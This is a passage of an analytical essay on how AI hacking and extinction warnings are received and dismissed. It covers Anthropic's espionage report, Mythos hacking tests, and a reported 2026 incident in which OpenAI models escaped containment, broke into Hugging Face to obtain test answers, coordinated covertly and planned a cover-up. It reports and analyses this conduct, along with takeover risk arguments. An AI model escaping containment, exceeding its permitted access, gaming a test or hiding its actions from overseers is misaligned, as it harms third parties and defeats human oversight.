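Other critics pointed to details missing from Anthropic's paper. Security companies that report an attack normally publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic published none. Kostas T, a consultant, called the paper "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist, who works in offensive security and writes as djnn, said it "smells like bullshit" and objected that it omitted the tools, the techniques, the kind of data stolen and any way for a defender to recognise an AI agent.

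Kevin Beaumont, who had rebutted the 80% ransomware figure, also complained about the missing indicators. He added that the attackers used only standard methods that existing tools could detect, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack. But she pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had actually accelerated, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the output was. Defenders would find it harder to learn from the case without those details.

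A third objection was that the story was implausible. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. The article also questioned how useful automation is when it succeeds so rarely. These are fair questions, but a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort. An operator who can attack ten times as many targets will, on average, succeed against twice as many even if each attempt is only a fifth as likely to work.

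The security researcher known as the Grugq wondered why Chinese spies would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also found their choice odd, since Anthropic was likely to notice them. She suggested they may have wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message.

Anthropic had given its critics some reason to distrust it. In its web summary of the report, it first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. In 2024 its security chief, Jason Clinton, had claimed that an earlier Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan then showed that the model had apparently invented both the bug in Clinton's example and the fix. But some of the exaggeration came from reporters. CyberScoop's article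 opened by saying that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had said that they attacked about 30 and breached a handful.

#### What does 80 to 90% mean?

The percentage depends on which work one counts. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time is at most about 14% in both, which fits the estimate.

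But these figures leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Suppose Claude worked for 900 hours and the operators for 100, making Claude's share 90%. If the operators had also spent 500 hours on the framework, Claude's share would fall to 60%. Both figures would be accurate, but only the 90% figure would support a headline about an attack without substantial human intervention. It would also be the better guide to later attacks that reuse the framework.

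#### What Anthropic supplied later

Within days, Klein said that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology companies, research laboratories and others it had agreements with, but didn't want to make them public. This answered the suspicion that there were none, but only for people who trusted Klein or had received the indicators. It did little to help a hospital that wanted to search its own network. Publication was possible, because the security company Volexity had published indicators the month before for a hacking group that it believed was using AI.

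On 26 November, 13 days after the report, Republican committee chairmen asked Anthropic to testify before Congress (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified under oath on 17 December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said Anthropic blamed China because the attackers' hidden network infrastructure pointed there, their targets matched those of earlier Chinese operations, and they kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. He estimated that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. He also conceded much of what Beaumont had said, testifying that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques and still needed a person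 at several points.

Graham was more cautious in his written statement than his audience was. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said the case proved that complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction". Graham also asked Congress to write government testing of AI models into law and to keep advanced chips from China. A suspicious listener could see a commercial benefit in the chip restrictions, since they would slow Chinese competitors, though Graham defended them on national security grounds.

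Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) published the techniques in June in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which matched the activity of 832 banned accounts with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, and had run Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools. Dozens of less dangerous accounts had used a similar range. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score because its framework let Claude carry out one step after another by itself. Anthropic devised the score itself, but the analysis shows how both sides could be right, since GTG-1002 used old methods, as Beaumont had said, but automated them in a new way.

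In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every type of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working. This time the case studies had a section for indicators of compromise, and an Associated Press story carried by WDBO noted that Anthropic had included pieces of malicious code and prompts. One case, in which Russian-speaking hackers redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware, overlapped with a report Microsoft had published in July. The critics' demand for evidence may have led Anthropic to include these details, although Anthropic hasn't said so.

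The general claim, that AI can carry out most steps of a real intrusion under human direction, therefore has much more support in December 2026 than a year earlier. The figure of 80 to 90% still comes from Anthropic's reading of its own logs. MITRE now lists the campaign in its ATT&CK catalogue and describes the attackers as probably linked to China, but the entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, follows Anthropic's account so closely that it adds little independent support.

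### Mythos and "fear-based marketing", April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. Instead, Anthropic let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws through a programme called Project Glasswing. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase were reportedly among the first. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

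#### Altman's argument

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded on the *Core Memory* podcast. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group and could justify this in many ways. He accepted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate, but he thought fear-based marketing was probably the most effective way for a company to justify keeping control of AI for "just us, because we're the trustworthy people". He compared Anthropic to someone who announces that they have built a bomb and are about to drop it on your head, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, but only if they choose you as a customer.

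The marketing argument is stronger than its three-word label suggests, and it doesn't require anyone to have lied. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell gets worldwide publicity and a respectable reason to choose its customers, and sceptics can't try the product. Those customers depend on the company for protection from a danger it helped create. Anthropic also had much to gain from looking powerful in April, when it was reportedly exploring a stock market listing.

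Altman's comparison also works only if the bomb is real, since a shelter from a bomb that can't explode would be worthless. So his argument is compatible with everything Anthropic said about Mythos's abilities. He is objecting to the decision about who gets to use the model.

Altman ran Anthropic's main competitor, and OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for similar reasons. In October 2023 LeCun had accused Altman himself, along with Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, of fear-mongering to capture regulators, as Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported. This history is a reason to discount Altman's opinion of Anthropic's motives, but not his reasoning about control.

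#### The British tests

Neowin's article ended by saying there was still no independent way to verify Anthropic's claims. But the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body with early access to Mythos, had already published results. AISI had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same tasks. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that AISI's job was to measure what Mythos could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

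The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. Taking over AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18, and Mythos's lead over Opus came mostly from the runs it finished.

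Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial machinery, so the failure doesn't show whether it could have attacked the machinery.

AISI's test networks had no defenders, and Mythos wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. Testers had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had got it inside, and couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In an article for the news site Digit, Quinn took the same results to mean that Anthropic's claim of a fundamental threat was still unsettled. Both readings are fair, because the tests showed that Mythos's hacking ability was more than a sales pitch but left open how much danger it posed to a well-run bank.

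In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, outperforming OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good models with success rates near 45% would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

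#### Could public models do the same?

AISI tested Mythos's ability to attack networks but did not test the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, looked at some of those flaws and reported that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of Mythos's analysis. Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun shared Aisle's post with the comment "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". In November he had accused Anthropic of deceiving others, but now he was accusing it of poor judgement. That charge is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was cynically selling fear.

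Aisle had picked out the relevant pieces of code before giving them to the smaller models. That makes the task much easier, because most of the work of finding a flaw in a large program is knowing where to look. A fair comparison would give each model the whole program. It would also include plenty of harmless code, since a model that reports a flaw in everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

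If Aisle was right, though, Mythos is less special than Anthropic claimed, and withholding it protects people less, because attackers can already use something almost as good. But the danger to software would be greater than Anthropic said, since the ability would be available to anyone. LeCun used Aisle's result to argue against worrying, when it is an argument against restricting Mythos.

#### Fixes and divided experts

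The flaws provide another test, because a software maker has to confirm a flaw before fixing it. One of Anthropic's first examples was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that the system's developers had already fixed. Later in April, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but it had little to gain from reporting flaws that didn't exist. It isn't clear from the total how many of these flaws an attacker could have used, and they are only a small part of the thousands of flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the public can check the rest only as software makers release fixes.

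Security companies that had used Mythos were impressed. Cisco's security chief said there was no going back, and CrowdStrike's chief technology officer said that AI could now do in minutes what had once taken months. *'Mythos Drama'* (Ziyauddin, 2026) contrasted this enthusiasm with LeCun's dismissal. Both companies knew the model first-hand, but they also sell protection against hackers, and Anthropic had chosen them as partners. Sceptics without access to the model couldn't check their claims.

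Some of the doubters were asking a different question. In *Mythos or mirage*, a blog post from the security company Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) told readers to look past the marketing to the operational burdens Mythos would bring to companies using it for defence. That view is consistent with all of AISI's numbers.

#### Who should control the model?

The argument about control continued after the tests. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to a large online audience, had objected in general terms to big AI companies that stress danger in order to block free open-source competitors. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. At a trade fair in Paris, LeCun attacked an American ban on distributing Anthropic's most advanced models and compared it to banning the printing press. "Safety yes,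 blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie.

Restricting access to AI models can hinder defenders too. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, was attacked, it couldn't use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones.

Anthropic said in its September report that all the malicious hacking it had found involved its less powerful models, and none involved Mythos or its sister model Fable. This could mean that the restrictions and safeguards worked, that few attackers had tried, or that the successful ones had escaped notice. By December 2026, outside tests had confirmed that Mythos could do much of what Anthropic said, but people who accepted those tests still disagreed about who should have access to it.

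### Did the labels delay testing or fixing?

| Label | Claim about ability | Claim about control | What the label answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks: "fear-mongering" | None about hacking | States may make large AI developers publish safety information | Control |
| LeCun: "scaring everyone" | Claude did most of the work in a real espionage campaign | Governments should regulate AI more strictly, as Murphy concluded | Mostly control |
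| Altman: "fear-based marketing" | Mythos can find and exploit serious flaws | Anthropic should choose who uses it | Control |

The labels were most relevant to the claims that no experiment could settle. It is reasonable to question a company's motives when it asks for power over who may use a technology, because the public has to trust the company with that power. Listeners go wrong when they use doubts about motive to judge claims that can be tested. A reader who heard "fear-based marketing" and concluded that Firefox had nothing to fix would have been wrong, and Altman hadn't said that.

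Anthropic also encouraged this confusion by presenting Mythos's ability and the need to restrict the model in a single announcement, so anyone who objected to the restriction seemed to be denying the ability. AISI avoided the problem by publishing its measurements without taking a position on whether Anthropic should release the model.

There is no sign that the labels delayed the official tests or the fixes. Congress called Anthropic to testify within two weeks of LeCun's accusation. AISI published its first results before Neowin reported Altman's remark, and Mozilla fixed the flaws in its software in the same month. The people who needed to run tests had private access to the evidence.

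Anthropic's own secrecy caused longer delays than its critics did. The company took more than six months to publish GTG-1002's techniques, and it didn't let most researchers test Mythos. Secrecy may have been the right choice in both cases, since details can help attackers, but critics who wanted evidence had to wait for Anthropic to provide it.

The effect on smaller organisations is harder to judge. A company without a Glasswing invitation had to decide in April whether to spend more on installing updates, and its managers may have heard the warnings called marketing before they heard of AISI. If some of them put off the work, no public record would show it. Anthropic was also unusually able to withstand the label because it had money to investigate attacks, allies in the industry and the chance to testify before Congress. An independent researcher labelled the same way by Altman or Sacks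 would have had none of these advantages.

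## Do people separate a specific AI attack from arguments about extinction?

People in the AI debate mostly use "doomer" for those who expect extinction. They may also come to use it for an engineer who reports that a particular model broke into a particular network, and listeners may then never ask for the network's records.

Two events in 2026 give some idea of whether people separate a specific AI attack from arguments about extinction. In July, OpenAI's models attacked another company, and in September, a researcher's resignation brought warnings of extinction to a huge audience.

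### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the site where people share AI models, announced that an intruder had broken into its internal systems. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, and that AI-driven attacks were "no longer theoretical". The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several company credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. It had logged more than 17,000 events from the attack and still didn't know which model was responsible. It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

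Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It said it had been testing how well they could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure their full ability. It had meant to keep the models in an isolated environment, but they escaped, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Although OpenAI had told the models to hack, it hadn't told them to attack Hugging Face.

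The models first tried to leave the test environment around 9 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI didn't realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them. In August, OpenAI confirmed in a technical report that it hadn't known about the break-in until a week afterwards (Fortune, 2026).

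Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked for it and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, so it doesn't cover how the company responded. Futrelle writes that about 1,200 AI agents took part and planned the attack, and a cover-up, on message boards they had set up themselves.

Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and described it publicly before anyone there knew that OpenAI was involved. This is much better evidence than Anthropic offered for the 2025 espionage campaign, because Anthropic relied almost entirely on its own logs.

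### Three kinds of hostile reply

Reuters also reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping the company's constraints. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, posted about the notes on Bluesky and received so many hostile replies that he sorted them into three kinds.

Some people called the attack a marketing stunt. One described the story as "basically a marketing pitch for their models" and mocked the anonymous sources. Newton called the idea ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, and law enforcement had become involved. He thought it more plausible that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

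The complaint about anonymous sources was fair for the notes, which Reuters couldn't link to the attack. But both companies had described the attack under their own names, so the complaint was a poor reason to doubt it.

Other evidence also counts against the marketing theory. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after the attack. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that a company wouldn't invent an incident that made it pause training, though the argument depends on Altman telling the whole truth. Alexander also points out that Hugging Face had its own message to promote, since its business benefits when people use open models. Its chief executive shared posts about a Chinese open model's "heroic stand" against the attack, but by Alexander's account, the model only analysed the records afterwards. Hugging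 Face's commercial interest is a reason to discount its claims about open models, but it doesn't suggest that the company helped to stage a break-in.

Other people told Newton there was nothing to worry about because an AI agent has no real agency. One wrote that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Newton answered that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. A third group said the attack only imitated the training data, since the model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton thought this might well be true, but that it made the problem worse. Newton added that a company whose data is being stolen won't care where the intruder got the idea.

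Only the people who called the attack a stunt denied that it had happened as described. The others disagreed about how to explain it, and a network administrator could hold either of their views and still take the attack seriously. Newton nevertheless describes all three arguments as "invitations to stop thinking about AI".

Objections to the wording can also lead to more criticism of the company. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that describing the AI as acting on its own draws some criticism away from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," Cools said. Like the Bluesky users, he objected to treating the AI as a person, but he used the objection to hold OpenAI responsible rather than to dismiss the danger.

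### What people discussed in one forum thread

Newton chose his examples from the hostile replies, so they can't show how common such replies were. A complete thread on Tildes, a small discussion site, gives a more balanced picture. It is titled *Unreleased OpenAI model escapes containment and hacks into Hugging Face*, and 59 of its 61 comments are visible. The table sorts the visible comments by main subject and totals their votes.

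| Main subject | Comments | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how the models got out, and whether better containment would have stopped them | 17 | 166 |
| Motive: what OpenAI stood to gain | 10 | 185 |
| Evidence: whether the published accounts were true and complete | 9 | 59 |
| Wording: how the company or the headline described the attack | 4 | 43 |
| Law and liability | 9 | 127 |
| Anything else, including jokes and imagined future attacks | 10 | 51 |

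These counts are only an illustration. They cover one thread on one site, and another reader would put some comments in different rows.

The first comment in the thread accused OpenAI of copying Anthropic's "fearmongering marketing tactics" and got 51 votes. A reply to it got 55, the most in the thread. The reply quoted someone on another site who wasn't sure whether OpenAI saw the story as publicity, but asked why the company should build systems it couldn't contain. Another reply pointed out that Hugging Face had announced the attack first. So the label started an argument about the attack but didn't keep people from discussing how it had worked.

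Comments about motive averaged about twice as many votes as comments about the mechanism (18.5 compared with 9.8). Readers may have preferred them, or more people may have seen them because most were near the top of the page. Not all of the comments about motive were dismissive. One participant argued that fear was a strange way to sell the product, because businesses wouldn't want a product they feared anywhere near their work.

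Nobody in the visible comments used the word "doomer", and extinction hardly came up. The participants who dismissed the attack did so because they distrusted AI companies. The first comment suggests that some of this distrust came from Anthropic's earlier warnings, such as those about Mythos, although Anthropic had nothing to do with this attack.

Anthropic's reputation also came up on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in a thread that mfiguiere (2026) started. One commenter listed two details that didn't seem to make sense and suspected OpenAI's staff of exaggerating a little, but didn't call it marketing because "this is after all, not Anthropic". The commenter asked, for example, why Hugging Face had investigated with a Chinese model if it had access to OpenAI's unrestricted ones. Within five minutes someone replied that Hugging Face had never had that access. A specific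 doubt like this is easier to resolve than a general charge of hype. Extinction came up in the same thread in a joke about a "good bot" that would eventually kill all humans because they had asked it for world peace.

Some experts accepted that the attack happened but doubted that it showed much about the new models. Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, who in 2008 had first doubted and then endorsed Dan Kaminsky's DNS warning. Ptacek believed that an open model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have done the same in most networks. He thought the attack surprised only people who had assumed that OpenAI's test environment was secure. A researcher could test his claim about older models by giving one the same task on a copy of the network. If Ptacek is right, the attack is weaker evidence about OpenAI's newest models but, as with Aisle's claim about Mythos, the danger is more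 widespread.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post had more than 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune.

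Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. He had long expected it to develop fairly gradually and safely.

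Coxon expected people to question his motive. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, as quoted in The Washington Times (2026). He added, without naming them, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid. If his account is accurate, they were softening their warnings, as research on stigma would predict.

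Coxon's main claims named no system, attack or test, so they weren't a concrete security warning. His claim about what the people building AI believe is still fairly easy to check with an anonymous survey, but nobody can check in advance whether AI will kill everyone by 2030.

Critics soon attacked Coxon himself. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) describes a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence, and lies about how long he had worked at Anthropic. The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative site, called him "this random guy" in an article about "AI hysteria". The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called him a "junior researcher" and found it odd that his resignation set off such a debate.

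Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, disagreed with Coxon about extinction but defended him against some of these attacks. He called it absurd to describe someone with more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI as entry-level. Marcus considered Coxon a useful witness to what people at the two companies think, because he had spent three years inside them, but not an authority on everything he said. Coxon's politics, whatever they were, wouldn't change the odds of extinction.

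Forlini objected instead that Coxon didn't tell people what to do. A good security warning usually tells users which fix to install.

### From a break-in to extinction

Some of the people giving warnings connected the attack with extinction, as critics of "doomers" did. Futrelle lists the summer's hacking incidents and then says Coxon made "the same basic point". He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the METR and Redwood analysis and felt the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra argued that future groups of agents could hide their activity better, so there might not be another warning as clear as this one.

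Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, was more careful. Astral Codex Ten quotes his reply to people who said the attack proved that current methods of alignment, or making AI behave as its developers intend, don't work. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't applied those methods to some of the models involved, in which case the attack couldn't show whether they work. He feared that people who claimed too much would "look foolish when more evidence comes out". They would also give critics a good reason to call them alarmist, and some of those critics might then doubt the attack too.

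A simple calculation shows how far the attack supports the larger argument. Suppose that an AI takeover requires models that break into other people's computers without being told to. Then

P(takeover) = P(such break-ins) × P(takeover, if such break-ins happen).

Before July, someone might have put the chance of such break-ins at 50% and the chance that they would lead to a takeover at 2%, which made a takeover 1% likely. After the attack, the first number is close to 100%, so this person's estimate should double to about 2%, and a takeover would still seem unlikely to them. Cotra and her critics disagree mainly about the chance that break-ins would lead to a takeover. Details of the attack, such as how well the agents coordinated, might raise that chance, but the theft of some test answers can't settle what it is.

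By the same calculation, doubting that AI will cause extinction is no reason to doubt the attack. Someone who thinks a takeover is 0.1% likely can still be certain that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, as long as they think such break-ins almost never lead to a takeover.

People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a mild attack as proof that AI is safe. Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for finding the outcome reassuring, and compares him to a patient with early cancer who decides it can't be serious because the first symptom was a slight cough. The comparison assumes that the danger will grow, which is the point in dispute. But Alexander is right that one mild case is weak evidence of how bad later ones could be.

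### Critics who accept specific dangers

Several prominent critics of extinction warnings kept the two claims apart, some of them for years. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for serious discussion of "actual risks" and complained of "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". The editorial applied the label to warnings about extinction, not to every warning about AI. But calling one set of risks "actual" assumes that the other isn't real, which is what the two sides disagree about.

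Marcus similarly says that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, but that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. Less than a month after rejecting Coxon's forecast, he warned that AI would cost lives and argued that the industry couldn't be left to regulate itself, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Someone who assumes that only doomers warn about AI would have trouble classifying him. Nirit Weiss-Blatt had already decided in 2023 that he wasn't a doomer.

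Ball makes a similar case but puts more of the blame on the industry. He argues that AI companies have set the terms of the debate by using old stories about intelligent machines and by encouraging the idea that only a few brilliant men can understand the technology. If the public believes that, it will also believe these men when they say their invention could kill everyone. Ball thinks critics should challenge the story instead of arguing about probabilities, and complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

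Ball has a point about the journalists, since helping to build a system doesn't make someone an expert on the future of humanity. But his own history of the idea makes it hard to believe that the industry imposed it. He traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI, and mentions that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely. AI companies may have adopted the idea because it suited them. Even if Ball is entirely right about extinction, his argument doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which the company itself was the first to report.

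The computer scientist Cal Newport combines a dismissive label with a specific warning. A participant in the Tildes thread credited him with the term "doom trolling", for companies publishing frightening stories about their own products. Newport finds the companies' boasting distasteful but thinks the danger is real. He argues that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm", and that unpredictable language models become dangerous once companies connect them to powerful digital tools. He compares giving hacking tools to AI agents to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog.

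Jerry Kaplan also treated the summer's incidents separately from arguments about extinction. In an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he explained why he rejects the doomers' case and discussed what the incidents did and didn't show.

These critics follow AI for a living, so they have had time to tell one claim from another. Someone who only sees headlines may not make that distinction.

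### What happens when people read about extinction?

The best evidence about ordinary readers comes from three experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi describe in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how big their impact would be.

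As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, the ratings for those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
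|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, so these probabilities are adjusted for the number of tests. Six of the seven changes were increases, but only the first was clearly larger than chance would explain.

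The exception is the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, which is close enough to take seriously, but the larger third study didn't replicate it. Based on the third study's unadjusted *p* value of 0.45, the true change there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is well outside the likely range.

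People distinguish the danger of extinction from present harms when researchers ask about each in turn. In the experiments, participants' answers about the two formed distinct groups in the statistical analysis, and participants thought the present harms much more likely.

Hoes and Gilardi studied whether extinction stories distract people, but not whether the stories make people distrust other warnings, which is the main worry of this section. None of their headlines called anyone a doomer. Participants didn't judge a report of a particular attack, and they answered soon after reading a handful of headlines, whereas the public had been hearing about AI doom for years before July 2026. Editors and ministers also have limited time, so extinction could crowd other subjects out of the news or a meeting even if readers cared about them as much as before.

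In a newer study, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate rapid growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They conclude from their message tests that nearer harms, including damage to relationships and mental health, make people more concerned. They want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that would do that rather than for effects on trust. If they are right, people might worry more about an attack on a company they use than about a forecast for the end of the decade.

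Researchers could test this directly by giving every participant the same accurate account of the Hugging Face attack. Before reading it, one group would read an extinction warning, a second would read the same warning with a comment mocking doomers, and a third would read neither. The researchers could then ask participants whether they believed the attack had happened and whether a company they worked for should check its own systems.

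### "Denialist" and "denier"

People who take AI risk seriously also use dismissive labels. Newton calls the people who argued with him "AI denialists", and Futrelle's title includes the word "deniers". Newton also compares those who saw a marketing stunt to climate deniers who say that scientists are "in it for the money". Like "doomer", these words put a person in a group, suggest that the person's reasons aren't honest, and let the speaker avoid answering them.

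"Denier" fits someone who has seen both companies' statements and still insists, without giving a reason, that no attack happened. But Newton applied "denialist" much more widely, including to people who talked about prompts and training data and weren't denying the attack. Newton wrote that denialists are "obsessed with the definitions of terms", which could also describe Cools, who wanted OpenAI to take more of the blame.

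Newton answered the arguments as well as labelling them, and he told readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic. A critic could use that connection to dismiss the column, as the Bluesky users dismissed OpenAI, but it would be an equally poor reason to ignore the facts in it.

The label can also discourage useful questions. The Hacker News commenter who found two puzzling details got a helpful answer, but someone who expects to be called a denier may not ask. These questions matter because not every report from that summer was as well supported as the one about Hugging Face. By mid-September, according to Futrelle, security researchers were blaming OpenAI's agents for attacks on more than two dozen other sites, which OpenAI hadn't confirmed. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents reached RubyGems, which distributes code used across the software industry, but it called their actions there "benign".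 The researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. Doubting either account isn't denial, and an independent expert with copies of the packages could find out which is right.

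## What gets a warning tested instead of labelled?

A warner's reputation matters less when others can check the evidence, but some evidence is harder to check than the RubyGems packages. Few people can judge a new theorem about encryption, and outsiders usually can't see a company's internal records.

### Bug reports that maintainers can reproduce

The simplest way to get a warning tested is to ask for something the listener can run. The project behind curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and is part of billions of devices, began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. In January 2024 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that he was receiving worthless AI-written reports, which took longer to reject than ordinary bad reports because they looked more convincing.

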